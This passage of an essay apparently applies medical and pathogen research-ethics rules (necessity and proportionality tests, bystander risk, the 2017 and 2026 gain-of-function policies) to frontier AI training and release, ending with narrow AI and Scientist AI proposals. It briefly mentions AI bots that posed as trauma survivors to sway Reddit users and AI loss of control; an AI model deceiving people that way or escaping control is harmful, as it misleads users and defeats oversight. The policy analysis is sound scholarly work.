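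### The US rule and its origins

In the United States, most federally funded research on people needs the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that often belongs to the researcher's university or hospital. Two of the conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020), which lawyers cite as 45 CFR 46.111(a), concern risk:

1. Researchers must minimize risks to subjects by using procedures that are consistent with sound research design and do not expose subjects to risk unnecessarily. Where appropriate, they must use procedures that the subjects are already undergoing for diagnosis or treatment.
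2. The risks must be reasonable in relation to any expected benefits to subjects and to the importance of the knowledge the study should produce.

These are a necessity condition and a proportionality condition. A safer procedure that would ruin the study is not an equal alternative, so researchers need not use it. Whether a procedure is necessary therefore depends on the research question. A team studying a drug's effect on liver tissue may need a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of the liver with a needle. The biopsy is unnecessary if the team only wants to know whether patients live longer. As with subgoals in public health, a narrow question can make a risky procedure look necessary.

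The duty goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi medical experiments. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) summarises the code as requiring the subjects' informed consent, a benefit to society, and the absence of any other way to gain the knowledge. Experimenters must also avoid unnecessary harm and be willing to stop. The US Belmont Report of 1979 followed outrage over the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed men with syphilis for four decades. The report called for a "systematic, nonarbitrary analysis of risks and benefits", but *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* (Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues, 2012) notes that ethicists still had no generally accepted method for doing one.

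### Net risks and component analysis

David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the net-risk test. A review board that uses it takes four steps:

1. It minimizes the risks of every intervention in the study.
2. It asks whether each intervention's potential clinical benefit to participants compensates for its risks and burdens. If so, the intervention is acceptable.
3. If not, the uncompensated part is a net risk. The board asks whether this is low enough and whether the intervention's social value justifies it.
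4. It adds up the net risks of all the interventions and checks that the total is not excessive.

In *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, Wendler (2006) explains that a review board should compare an intervention with the available alternatives, including doing nothing. So an experimental drug that helps patients still poses a net risk if the standard drug would help them more. Doctors should not impose any net risk in ordinary care, but researchers may impose a small one.

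Wendler and Miller were responding to component analysis, a method by Charles Weijer and Paul Miller. A board using this method first sorts a study's procedures into therapeutic ones, which might directly benefit participants, and non-therapeutic ones, which serve only the research. A therapeutic procedure must be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable given the potential benefits to participants. It also requires clinical equipoise, an honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is better. For a non-therapeutic procedure, researchers must minimize the risks, which must be reasonable given the knowledge they expect to gain. If the participants are vulnerable, those risks must be no more than slightly above minimal.

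### A drug trial with a research biopsy

Suppose patients with a liver disease join a trial in which half receive the standard drug, which they would have taken anyway, and half receive a new one. On the standard drug, 100 patients in 1,000 get seriously worse within a year and 10 suffer a serious side effect. Early studies suggest that the figures for the new drug are 70 and 30. If all these outcomes are equally bad, patients would suffer 100 serious harms per 1,000 on the new drug and 110 on the standard drug, so the new drug poses no net risk.

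The researchers also plan to give every patient a liver biopsy purely for research, which causes serious bleeding in 5 patients per 1,000. The biopsy's net risk is the full 5 per 1,000, because patients on the standard drug get nothing in return for it and the others could have the new drug without it. A board that judged the study as a whole might instead offset this risk against the new drug's benefit and conclude that patients on that drug are still better off by 5 per 1,000.

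The board first tries to reduce that risk. Suppose the study needs only 100 tissue samples, and 60 of the patients are due to have a biopsy for their own care. The researchers can use spare tissue from those 60 and perform only 40 extra biopsies, which cuts the expected number of serious bleeds from 1 to 0.2. Each of the 40 patients still faces a risk of 5 per 1,000, so the board must decide whether that is low enough and whether the knowledge justifies it. If two research scans each add 0.5 per 1,000, the board must judge the total risk of 6 per 1,000.

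Component analysis would probably give the same result, as long as experts still disagree about which drug is better. But if they agreed that the new drug was slightly worse, with 112 serious harms per 1,000, there would be no equipoise, and component analysis would rule out the trial. Under the net-risk test, the extra 2 harms per 1,000 would be a net risk, which a board could accept if, for example, the new drug were cheap enough for many more people to afford.

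### Objections to both methods

Supporters of the net-risk test object that component analysis relies on an unclear distinction between therapeutic and non-therapeutic procedures. For example, a scan might both guide a patient's treatment and supply study data. The distinction is also a problem in cluster trials, which assign whole groups, such as villages or hospitals, to a treatment. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* says it is unclear whether component analysis applies to such trials.

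Weijer and Miller replied in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007) that the rival net risks test fails to protect subjects, explain how doctors may offer their patients a place in a trial, or set consistent standards. The complaint about standards is partly justified, because the test does not define a "sufficiently low" risk. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* treats the upper limit on net risk as an open question even for adults who consent. But component analysis relies on the word "reasonable", which is just as vague.

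Bernabe and colleagues criticise both methods for merging four tasks: identifying the possible harms and benefits, judging how much they matter, finding ways to reduce the harms or increase the benefits, and deciding whether to go ahead. Sponsors have the expertise to identify harms, but Bernabe and colleagues would leave the final decision to the board.

According to *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment*, both methods are better than judging a study as a whole at finding risks for which participants get nothing in return. A later version of the net-risk test, by Rid and Wendler, partly gives up this advantage by letting a board ask whether the benefits of other interventions justify a net risk. In the liver trial, each patient has an even chance of getting the new drug, so the expected gain is 5 per 1,000, which would exactly offset the biopsy's risk.

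### Separating the steps of an AI project

An AI project can be divided in the same way. The developer trains a model and uses it internally. It may then release the model as an online service, publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model), or both. Once it publishes the weights, the developer cannot take them back, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

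The table breaks down the earlier example, in which frontier AI removed 6 points of other danger and added 3, and extends it to publishing the weights. All the figures are invented.

| Step | Other danger removed | Danger added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0.2 |
| Internal use | 0 | 0.8 |
| Release as an online service | 6 | 2 |
| Publication of the weights | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4.5 |

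The project as a whole removes more danger than it adds, so a reviewer who looked only at the totals would approve it. But publishing the weights adds 1.5 points of danger and removes only half a point. The benefits of the online service cannot make up for this, because people could have the service even if the weights were not published, just as patients could have the drug without the biopsy.

Training does not remove any danger by itself, but a company has to train a model before releasing it, so a reviewer should judge training together with the steps that depend on it. Internal use is harder to classify because testing a model before release is part of releasing it safely, but using it to speed up the company's own research may not be. If the company never releases the model, the public may bear the risks of training and internal use for little or no benefit.

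Who benefits also matters. A lower risk of pandemics benefits everyone, but a subscriber's convenience and a shareholder's profit do nothing for someone who never uses AI. Under the net-risk test, those gains cannot offset the risk to that person, though the subscriber's convenience may count towards the project's social value.

Wendler's method also requires comparing frontier AI with narrow systems. In the first version of the illustration, total danger was 2.5 points lower with narrow systems than with frontier AI, so frontier AI would pose a net risk of 2.5 points.

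That result assumes the narrow systems are available. Wendler notes that an experimental treatment may compare well with the alternatives in a poor country, where children would otherwise get no treatment, but badly in a rich one. Researchers could therefore exploit people who have no better option. A developer could likewise benefit from a lack of alternatives by spending all its money on general models and then pointing out that nobody has built the narrow ones.

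### Risk without consent

Research volunteers can refuse to join a study or leave it later, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the head of the AI company, the driver asks the passengers first.

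Häggström still doubts that medical consent can work for a whole society. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and without a veto the consent would not be individual. Van de Poel adds that developers may be unable to identify everyone affected, or to tell them about risks that nobody yet understands. A vote might provide collective consent, which is a different standard from individual consent.

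Research ethics also has rules for people who cannot consent. If a research procedure will not benefit the children who undergo it, most guidelines allow it only when the risks are low. US rules define minimal risk by comparison with the risks of daily life and routine medical examinations. The public is more like these children than like adult volunteers, which suggests a similarly low limit on risks from AI that are not offset by benefits to the public.

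Wendler points out that the daily-life standard seems to allow researchers to expose children in a war zone to enormous risks. South African guidelines avoid this by referring to daily life in a stable society. For the same reason, a developer could not defend a 3 percent risk of catastrophe by saying that people already face a 10 percent risk from other causes. Those other risks support the developer's case only if AI would reduce them.

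A standard designed for individual risks can miss the scale of a shared risk. A one-in-a-million chance of death is small for one person, but Häggström calculates that the same chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

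Risks also accumulate across models, so the last step of the net-risk test should cover more than a single project. Häggström warns that a developer who accepts a 2 percent chance of extinction for one model would presumably accept it for the next. If each release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of extinction would exceed 50 percent after 35 releases.

### New technology as a social experiment

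Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, even if nobody intends it as one. While the technology is new, developers can still change it but do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, society may depend on it too heavily to change it. The technology scholar David Collingridge called this the control dilemma.

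Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually and learning from what happens, subject to 16 conditions based on those for medical research. Developers should first use every other reasonable way to learn about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. They should then contain the risks as far as reasonably possible, expand in deliberate steps, monitor the results and be able to stop. Approval by a democratically legitimate body replaces individual consent, but the people affected should still be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it.

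An online AI service could meet several of these conditions, because the company can start with a few users and shut the service down if something goes wrong. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't meet the condition of being able to stop. With either kind of release, people who never use AI can't withdraw from the risk of a catastrophe.

Van de Poel's conditions require developers to consider other ways of learning about a technology, but not other technologies that would bring the same benefits, a comparison that matters for AI. The conditions also don't require the benefits to outweigh the risks. A reasonable expectation of social benefit is enough, because van de Poel thinks developers of a new technology seldom know enough to weigh its benefits against its risks.

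Gradual introduction works best when early failures are small. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where an employer could try a system in one office before using it everywhere. But a loss of control might begin while the developer is still using the model internally, before any gradual release. Van de Poel warns that unlikely disasters, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet, can distract people from more important problems. Experts disagree about whether losing control of AI is that unlikely.

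In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Linnet Taylor describes generative AI as an unregulated experiment on the public. Taylor's examples include students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs with invented citations. Taylor objects that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety when they are the experiment's subjects.

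Research ethics can protect AI systems as well as the public. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) draws on rules for human and animal experiments to argue that organisations should develop possibly conscious AI only if doing so would contribute significantly to certain goals, such as protecting conscious AI systems in future. Animal researchers already follow a rule of replacement, which requires them to use a method without animals where one will do.

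### Subjects and bystanders

If members of the public are subjects, as Taylor argues, they have a strong claim to be asked for consent and to be able to withdraw. But people can be at risk from an experiment without being its subjects. In some HIV studies, patients stop taking their drugs and might infect their partners. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* rejects a proposal to call those partners participants, because nobody is studying them, but agrees that they need protection. Someone who never uses AI is in a similar position to those partners.

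Users can be research subjects, as when researchers at the University of Zurich secretly deployed AI bots on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, to see whether the bots could change people's opinions. Some bots posed as members of particular professions or as people who had suffered trauma. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, notes that such experiments may also harm a community and its shared norms, which rules about individual consent do not address.

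Bystanders have less protection than research subjects. According to *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, US rules set no specific limit on the risks to people outside a study and do not require their consent. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) describe encountering this problem on a panel considering whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. The volunteers might have infected other people through sex, pregnancy or mosquitoes. The US National Institutes of Health put the proposed trial on hold, according to UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*.

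SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, has since recommended that review boards minimize risks to bystanders when these exceed the risks of daily life. Its *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) cites the Tuskegee study as a precedent. From 1975, the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and 2 grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because of the study.

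SACHRP would have boards consider how likely, serious and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly the research causes it. If a volunteer in an infection study infects a relative, the harm is direct. If a doctor then gives that relative an unusual drug that causes a rare reaction, the reaction is too remote to count. Under this standard, as under the harm principle, a developer's loss of control over its own model would probably count, but a terrorist's misuse of a published model might not.

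Australia's national statement on research ethics, which SACHRP quotes, provides a closer precedent for catastrophic risk. It requires committees that review animal-to-human transplants to consider unknown risks and the potential for catastrophic harm, since a new infection could spread beyond the patient.

### Who would review a developer

The US rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, so a company that pays for its own training run usually does not need a review board's approval. Taylor's statement that generative AI has no formal mechanism for considering potential harms is no longer quite true, because New York and California now have frontier AI laws and some developers let the government test their models. But none of these arrangements requires a developer to convince an independent board that it has minimized the risk.

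Developers have mostly carried out all four of Bernabe and colleagues' tasks themselves. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, in which the company rated each model's dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and used the highest rating as the overall one. OpenAI also set the thresholds and decided what it would do when a model crossed one. Staying below a threshold limits the risk but does not show that the developer has minimized it.

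A review board does not guarantee good conduct either. According to *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025), the Zurich researchers changed their Reddit experiment without notifying their board. University boards may also be the wrong bodies to oversee AI. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* opposes making these boards responsible for harms to groups because they are already overburdened. SACHRP suggests that boards rely on specialist committees where these exist, as many institutions do for radiation and biological safety. An independent committee of AI experts could similarly review training runs and releases.

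### Long-range effects

Even an expert committee could not follow the US rule unchanged. Under the rule, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as research risks. SACHRP interprets this as excluding speculative harms that depend on a chain of later events. For example, a board reviewing a study of aggression in the brothers of young offenders should consider whether the study might stigmatise their families, but not whether politicians might respond by forcing such families into boot-camp programmes.

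If an AI company published a cheaper way to train models and someone else used it to build a dangerous one, the rule would probably exclude any resulting harm. Harm from the company's own model is different, because a model is a working product as well as a source of knowledge. Publishing the weights falls in between, since the company supplies the product but other people decide how to use it.

The exclusion is also one-sided, because a board may still count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour. Taken literally, the rule would let a board count medicines that others might discover from an AI developer's results, but not weapons they might build with the same results. This matters little for most drug trials, because their findings are rarely dangerous. But many of the largest possible benefits and harms of frontier AI are long-range effects, so a fair review has to count both.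 US reviewers of dangerous pathogen research already consider how others might misuse the results.

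## The "no less risky method" rule in dangerous pathogen research

Those reviewers apply rules that grew out of two experiments on bird flu. The H5N1 virus has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but rarely spreads between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka modified H5N1 so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which mutations would make that possible.

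Gerald Parker, who later chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), described the dispute to Congress in *Statement for the Record* (2023). He recalled that security experts feared terrorists or hostile states would copy the published methods. The scientists replied that the work was essential for public health and that existing oversight was enough. Journals published both papers in 2012, after the NSABB reviewed revised drafts.

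Critics also began to worry about accidents. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at leading American laboratories, the White House paused funding for some of this work. According to Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016), the pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the respiratory route. (MERS is caused by a relative of the SARS virus.) Scientists call such experiments gain-of-function research because the virus gains an ability.

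During the pause, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific spent eight months assessing the research. Its lead investigator, Casagrande (2016), told the NSABB that the study compared the benefits of gain-of-function work with those of alternative research. A necessity test requires the same comparison.

### The eight criteria of 2017

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set the terms for ending the pause. OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) contains eight principles, which the health department adopted that December in HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). They apply to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent and that are then likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. A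 project had to meet all eight:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. There are "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" at less risk.
5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
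6. They will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to manage the risks throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion requires the pathogen to be dangerous, presumably to stop researchers from creating a threat that would never otherwise exist. The NSABB had proposed a stricter version, which required that the pathogen could arise naturally. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, notes that OSTP's wording also allows research on threats that people might engineer.

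The third criterion is a proportionality test and the fourth is a necessity test. Evans argues that the fourth is so permissive that it is unclear whether any experiment would fail it.

### "Feasible" and "equally efficacious"

The HHS framework does not define "feasible". A safer method might be possible in principle but too expensive for the applicant, or require equipment the applicant lacks. If feasibility depends on the applicant, a laboratory that specialises in modifying live viruses will have fewer feasible alternatives than other laboratories, so it will pass the test more easily. Reviewers who want to protect the public should ask whether any laboratory could use the safer method.

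The requirement that an alternative be "equally efficacious" is the strict rule that Allen and Selgelid defend in public health, and it has the same weakness in pathogen research. In an example from Evans, one experiment has a 90 percent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 10 million people and a 0.01 percent chance of starting a pandemic that kills 1 billion. On average, it saves 9 million people and kills 100,000. A second experiment has the same chances of success and disaster, but its vaccine would save 9.9 million people and its pandemic would kill 10 million. On average, it saves 8.91 million people and kills 1,000.

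The second experiment is slightly better overall and a hundred times less deadly, but its benefit is 1 percent smaller. The fourth criterion therefore does not require anyone to choose it, and the first experiment easily passes the third criterion. Evans concludes that reviewers should look for the best balance of benefit and risk among the available experiments.

### "The same question"

Evans objects mainly to the words "the same question". In the life sciences, a different method usually answers a slightly different question, so a safer experiment seldom counts as an alternative.

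In some cases, the clause rules out a riskier experiment because a safer one would answer the same question. For example, researchers can test whether a virus with a new surface protein could attach to human cells by using a weakened virus, or the protein alone with no live virus. But the ferret teams wanted to know which mutations would let particular strains spread through the air, and the direct way to find out is to make such a virus and see whether it spreads.

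The table shows how the same ferret experiment fares as the description of its purpose gets broader.

| Stated purpose | Safer alternatives that count |
|---|---|
| Find the mutations that let this strain of H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets | Almost none |
| Find the features that let flu viruses spread through the air among mammals | Studies of weakened viruses, single proteins, or strains that already spread |
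| Help health agencies recognise a dangerous bird flu early | All of these, plus wider sampling of birds and farm workers |
| Reduce deaths in the next flu pandemic | All of these, plus better vaccines, antiviral drugs and ventilation |

Under the first description, the experiment is necessary almost by definition. Under the last, almost no experiment would look necessary, because the aim is so broad that reviewers would have to compare a virology experiment with better ventilation. Those two don't compete, since a government can pay for both.

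When reviewers look for alternatives, they could reasonably compare projects by the benefit that researchers use to justify the risk. Evans observes that advocates of gain-of-function work defend it mainly as a means to something else, such as vaccines or disease surveillance. If better surveillance outweighs the risk under the third criterion, reviewers applying the fourth should ask whether a safer project would improve surveillance as much. Otherwise an applicant can claim a large public benefit when reviewers weigh the risk, then count only methods that answer the same narrow technical question as alternatives.

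In defense of the ferret experiments, Arturo Casadevall and colleagues argued in 2014 that gain-of-function work proves that a virus can become transmissible, while other methods can only suggest it. But critics doubt that the mutations selected in a laboratory are the ones that would arise in wild birds. A surveillance agency might learn more from a less precise method that covers many strains. The value of the extra certainty depends on what health officials would do differently if they had it.

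Another reply is that scientists should be free to choose their own questions. Evans accepts that this freedom has value in itself but points out that research ethics already limits it to protect other people and that funders decide which questions get money.

### The advisory board's rewording

The NSABB's 2016 report was looser than the rule OSTP derived from it. In the report, the NSABB asked reviewers to consider safer approaches that would give "the same or very similar information". Evans thinks this wording is an improvement, but how similar two pieces of information are still depends on what someone wants them for.

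When the NSABB reviewed the policy again in 2022, it proposed that the test for alternatives refer to the benefit sought instead of the research question. Its *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* would require that there be "no feasible, scientifically sound alternative ways of obtaining the benefits sought". Reviewers would then remove any risk not needed to answer an important scientific question and ask whether the benefits justify the risk that remains. The working group wanted to bring the policy into line with the Belmont Report.

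Reviewers sensibly check first whether a different project would bring the same benefit, and only then look for safer ways to carry out the proposed one. The 2017 wording omitted the first check.

The version of the report that went to the full board in January 2023 called for guidelines to ensure that there were "no feasible alternative methods of obtaining the relevant benefits" at less risk (NSABB slides, 2023). Members voted unanimously to finalise the report with clarifications that would not change the intent of its recommendations (NSABB, *Meeting Minutes*, 2023). Alex John London, a philosopher on the board, said scientists should discuss how to find socially valuable research methods that carry less risk.

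The new wording also drops "equally efficacious", which might let reviewers prefer Evans's second experiment. But it leaves open how much of the benefit an alternative must provide and who decides which benefits are relevant. An applicant could still give "a complete list of the mutations that make H5N1 transmissible" as the benefit. The change works only if reviewers insist on a benefit that people outside the laboratory would recognise, such as fewer infections or an earlier warning.

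### Four projects in seven years

HHS reviewed only four projects under the 2017 framework. The official record is *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency. Funders referred two bird flu projects in 2018, and reviewers approved both with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. For both, they found that no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk.

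One of the two projects was called "Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals". If reviewers took the research question from the title, that would explain why they found no alternative. But outsiders cannot check, because the record includes the finding but not the reasoning. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, complained that HHS had not named the reviewers or released their risk-benefit analysis. They wanted the government to publish such analyses, with any dissenting views, before it funded the work.

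Reviewers rejected the high-risk parts of the other two projects, which funders referred in 2019 and 2024. NIH, the government's main funder of medical research, funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one. The record does not show which criteria these proposals failed, so there is no public evidence that the alternatives clause ever stopped an experiment.

Much research never reached the reviewers. Funding agencies decided which projects to refer, and the framework excluded surveillance and vaccine development. It also covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The NSABB warned that requiring both could miss dangerous work, such as research on a virus that spreads very easily but kills a smaller share of the people it infects. OSTP's guidance did not bind other agencies.

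The rule also did not cover privately funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had been asking since 2009 for a single government body to assess the risk from privately funded research without oversight. At the NSABB's 2023 meeting, the bioethicist Nir Eyal said that such research should always face outside review. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) pointed to a partial precedent in NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines, which cover even privately funded projects at institutions that receive NIH support for recombinant DNA research.

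### What the alternatives can and cannot do

One safer approach is the loss-of-function study. Researchers take a virus that already has an ability, such as a seasonal flu strain that spreads between people, and disable parts of it to see which parts the ability depends on. The altered virus should be less dangerous than the original. The drawback is that a feature that seasonal flu needs to spread between people may not be the one H5N1 lacks.

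Surveillance means collecting and sequencing viruses from birds, farm animals and patients. It can find threats that no researcher has thought of. But a genetic sequence is a useful warning only if someone knows what its mutations do, and supporters of gain-of-function research say that their experiments provide this knowledge. Some critics think computer models could be as effective as these experiments, according to Congressional Research Service (2025).

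Gryphon Scientific's assessment is the best evidence on how often the alternatives are good enough. As Evans reports it, gain-of-function work was uniquely useful for 9 of 24 scientific and public-health goals in influenza research, and for 3 of 13 in research on the SARS and MERS viruses. For most goals, the case for necessity was weak. But a rule that assumed there was always a safer method would have been wrong for more than a third of the influenza goals. Evans suggests building on this work by funding comparisons of whole types of experiment, so that reviewers don't have to start from nothing each time.

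### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the U.S. Government issued a policy that put research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and other research open to misuse, under one system of review. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff assessed the policy, describe it as quickly rescinded. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it in Executive Order 14292. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, it called for an end to federal funding of such work by foreign entities in countries such as China.

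The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, supersedes the 2024 policy and OSTP's 2017 guidance. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Research meets this definition if it could cause significant harm to society and it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, more harmful or resistant to treatment.

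The policy no longer includes an alternatives criterion. Researchers whose work might fall under the ban must submit a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiment outside the prohibited category, which may push researchers towards safer methods. But once a project is outside that category, the policy does not require them to consider whether an even safer one would do. Necessity is a criterion only in the rules for faster review. Research whose benefits exceed its risks is eligible if it is "necessary to facilitate an effective response measure" in a declared emergency, or if it is critical to national security.

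A new independent body will review borderline projects, and it could restore the criterion because the policy lets it write its own criteria. Agencies had 90 days to set up the body and 120 days to publish guidance. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects would stay paused until its own requirements were in place.

Without a necessity test, the new policy can block an experiment that is the only route to an important vaccine, or allow a borderline experiment when a safer one would be just as useful. The government answers the first objection by arguing that in clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks, so the work should not go ahead at all. If so, proportionality alone rules out the experiment. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible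 harm, so the ban is less absolute than the title suggests.

Virologists had already objected to the milder changes the NSABB proposed in 2023, and their objections apply more strongly to a ban. Jeremy Kamil argued that the largest new viral threats come from nature and warned against delaying work on antiviral drugs. Seema Lakdawala said it is difficult to predict how a virus will spread among people. Under the 2026 policy, whether a project is legal to fund can depend on such a prediction, and a researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Cautious researchers may therefore avoid useful experiments that the policy allows.

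The list of outcomes is also broad. During the 2014 pause, officials let some MERS studies resume because the studies aimed to develop an animal model of the disease. Evans thinks gain-of-function methods may be uniquely suited to developing such models. Adapting the virus to a new animal would alter its host range, which is one of the seven outcomes, so the project would now depend on whether reviewers thought it could seriously harm society.

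One advantage of such a ban over the old clause is that an applicant cannot get round it by asking a narrower question, because the definition depends largely on what the experiment might produce.

The ban covers only federally funded research, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. It also exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Someone could therefore use an AI system to design a dangerous virus without breaching the policy, which would apply once someone sought federal funds to make the virus.

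### A clause for AI training runs

A version of the rule for AI might allow a developer to begin a large training run only if no feasible project, or set of projects, would provide the public benefits claimed for the run to an adequate degree and at less risk. Like the NSABB's rule, this version is framed in terms of benefits. "Adequate" replaces "equally efficacious" so that a safer project need not match the risky one exactly. "Feasible" would have to mean feasible for anyone with comparable resources, or a company could satisfy the rule by citing its own lack of expertise in safer systems.

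Developers could still game the clause by describing the benefit too broadly. If the stated purpose is "a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work", only general AI can achieve it, just as only a transmissible H5N1 virus could show that H5N1 can become transmissible. Reviewers would have to ask what the system is for. If it is meant to help develop new medicines, specialized AI becomes a possible alternative.

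A developer might then list medicines, clean energy and better schools together and argue that no single safer system offers all three. The words "set of projects" are meant to prevent this argument. Reviewers should also assess each benefit separately, since a risky run may be necessary for only one of them, and that benefit may be too small to justify the risk.

A company can also get around the rule by including a deadline in the benefit it promises. For example, it can promise a cure within two years and dismiss every alternative that would take three. Having the cure a year earlier may be a real benefit, but the developer should have to show what would be lost by waiting.

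The rule is hardest to apply when a developer wants to train a dangerous model to learn how to control one. The developer's argument closely resembles the one for the ferret experiments. Small models with deliberately added faults would be safer to study, but the results might not carry over to a much more capable system, whose faults may be different. Reviewers could ask which safety decision the larger training run would inform, and whether researchers had already learned what they could from smaller models.

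The exemptions to such a rule need as much care as its wording. HHS's framework exempted vaccine development, and an AI rule that exempted "safety research" would encourage companies to relabel their training runs as safety research. A rule that applied only when a developer expected its model to be dangerous would be even weaker, because developers would decide whether it covered them.

Opponents of AI could manipulate the clause too. An official who wanted to block every run could define the benefit as "better health" and propose spending the money on clean water instead, or name a safer system that nobody knows how to build. To count as an alternative, a project should have a plausible plan, a cost estimate and some evidence that it would work. The official should also have to publish the comparison, as Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted HHS to do.

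HHS could enforce its criteria by withholding grants. Most frontier developers don't need grants, so a clause for training runs would have to be part of a licence.

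## Narrow AI as a less risky way to the same benefits

The safer project that people most often propose in place of general AI is a set of narrow, specialised systems. General AI here means systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The argument against building it has three premises:

1. Specialised systems can provide the benefits that developers promise from general AI.
2. Specialised systems carry less catastrophic risk.
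3. Taking a risk is unnecessary if a less risky course would bring the same benefits.

If all three premises are true, building general AI fails the necessity condition. The third premise restates that condition, so a developer who claims that general AI is necessary has to dispute the first or the second. The first may be true of only some benefits.

General models already exist, so in late 2026 the argument applies mainly to the next, more capable ones. A developer who wants to train one should have to show that it would bring benefits that specialised systems and today's general models together could not provide.

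### Proposals for safer systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing very capable AI as a single agent with a goal. He argued that a large collection of services could do the same work, with each service completing a bounded task and then stopping. In drug development, for example, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules and a third predict side effects, while people chose among the results. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving even though no part of it had long-term goals.

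Drexler's idea of AI services does not depend on how developers train the models. Many readers took him to expect a separate model for every task, but developers trained large general models and adapted them to many tasks. A general model can still do a bounded job and stop.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, made a more restrictive proposal in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is very good at its task but is neither general nor autonomous, and a driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Under this proposal, governments would stop developers from combining all three properties. In a later chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre encourages developers to build many other kinds of AI that remain human tools. According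 to the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's more recent essay series calls for purpose-built tools backed by legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping AI general but making it non-agentic. This "Scientist AI" would explain the world and estimate probabilities, but developers would not train it to pursue goals. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also check the actions an AI agent proposes and block the dangerous ones.

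*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator estimates how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because the generator can act only with the estimator's approval.

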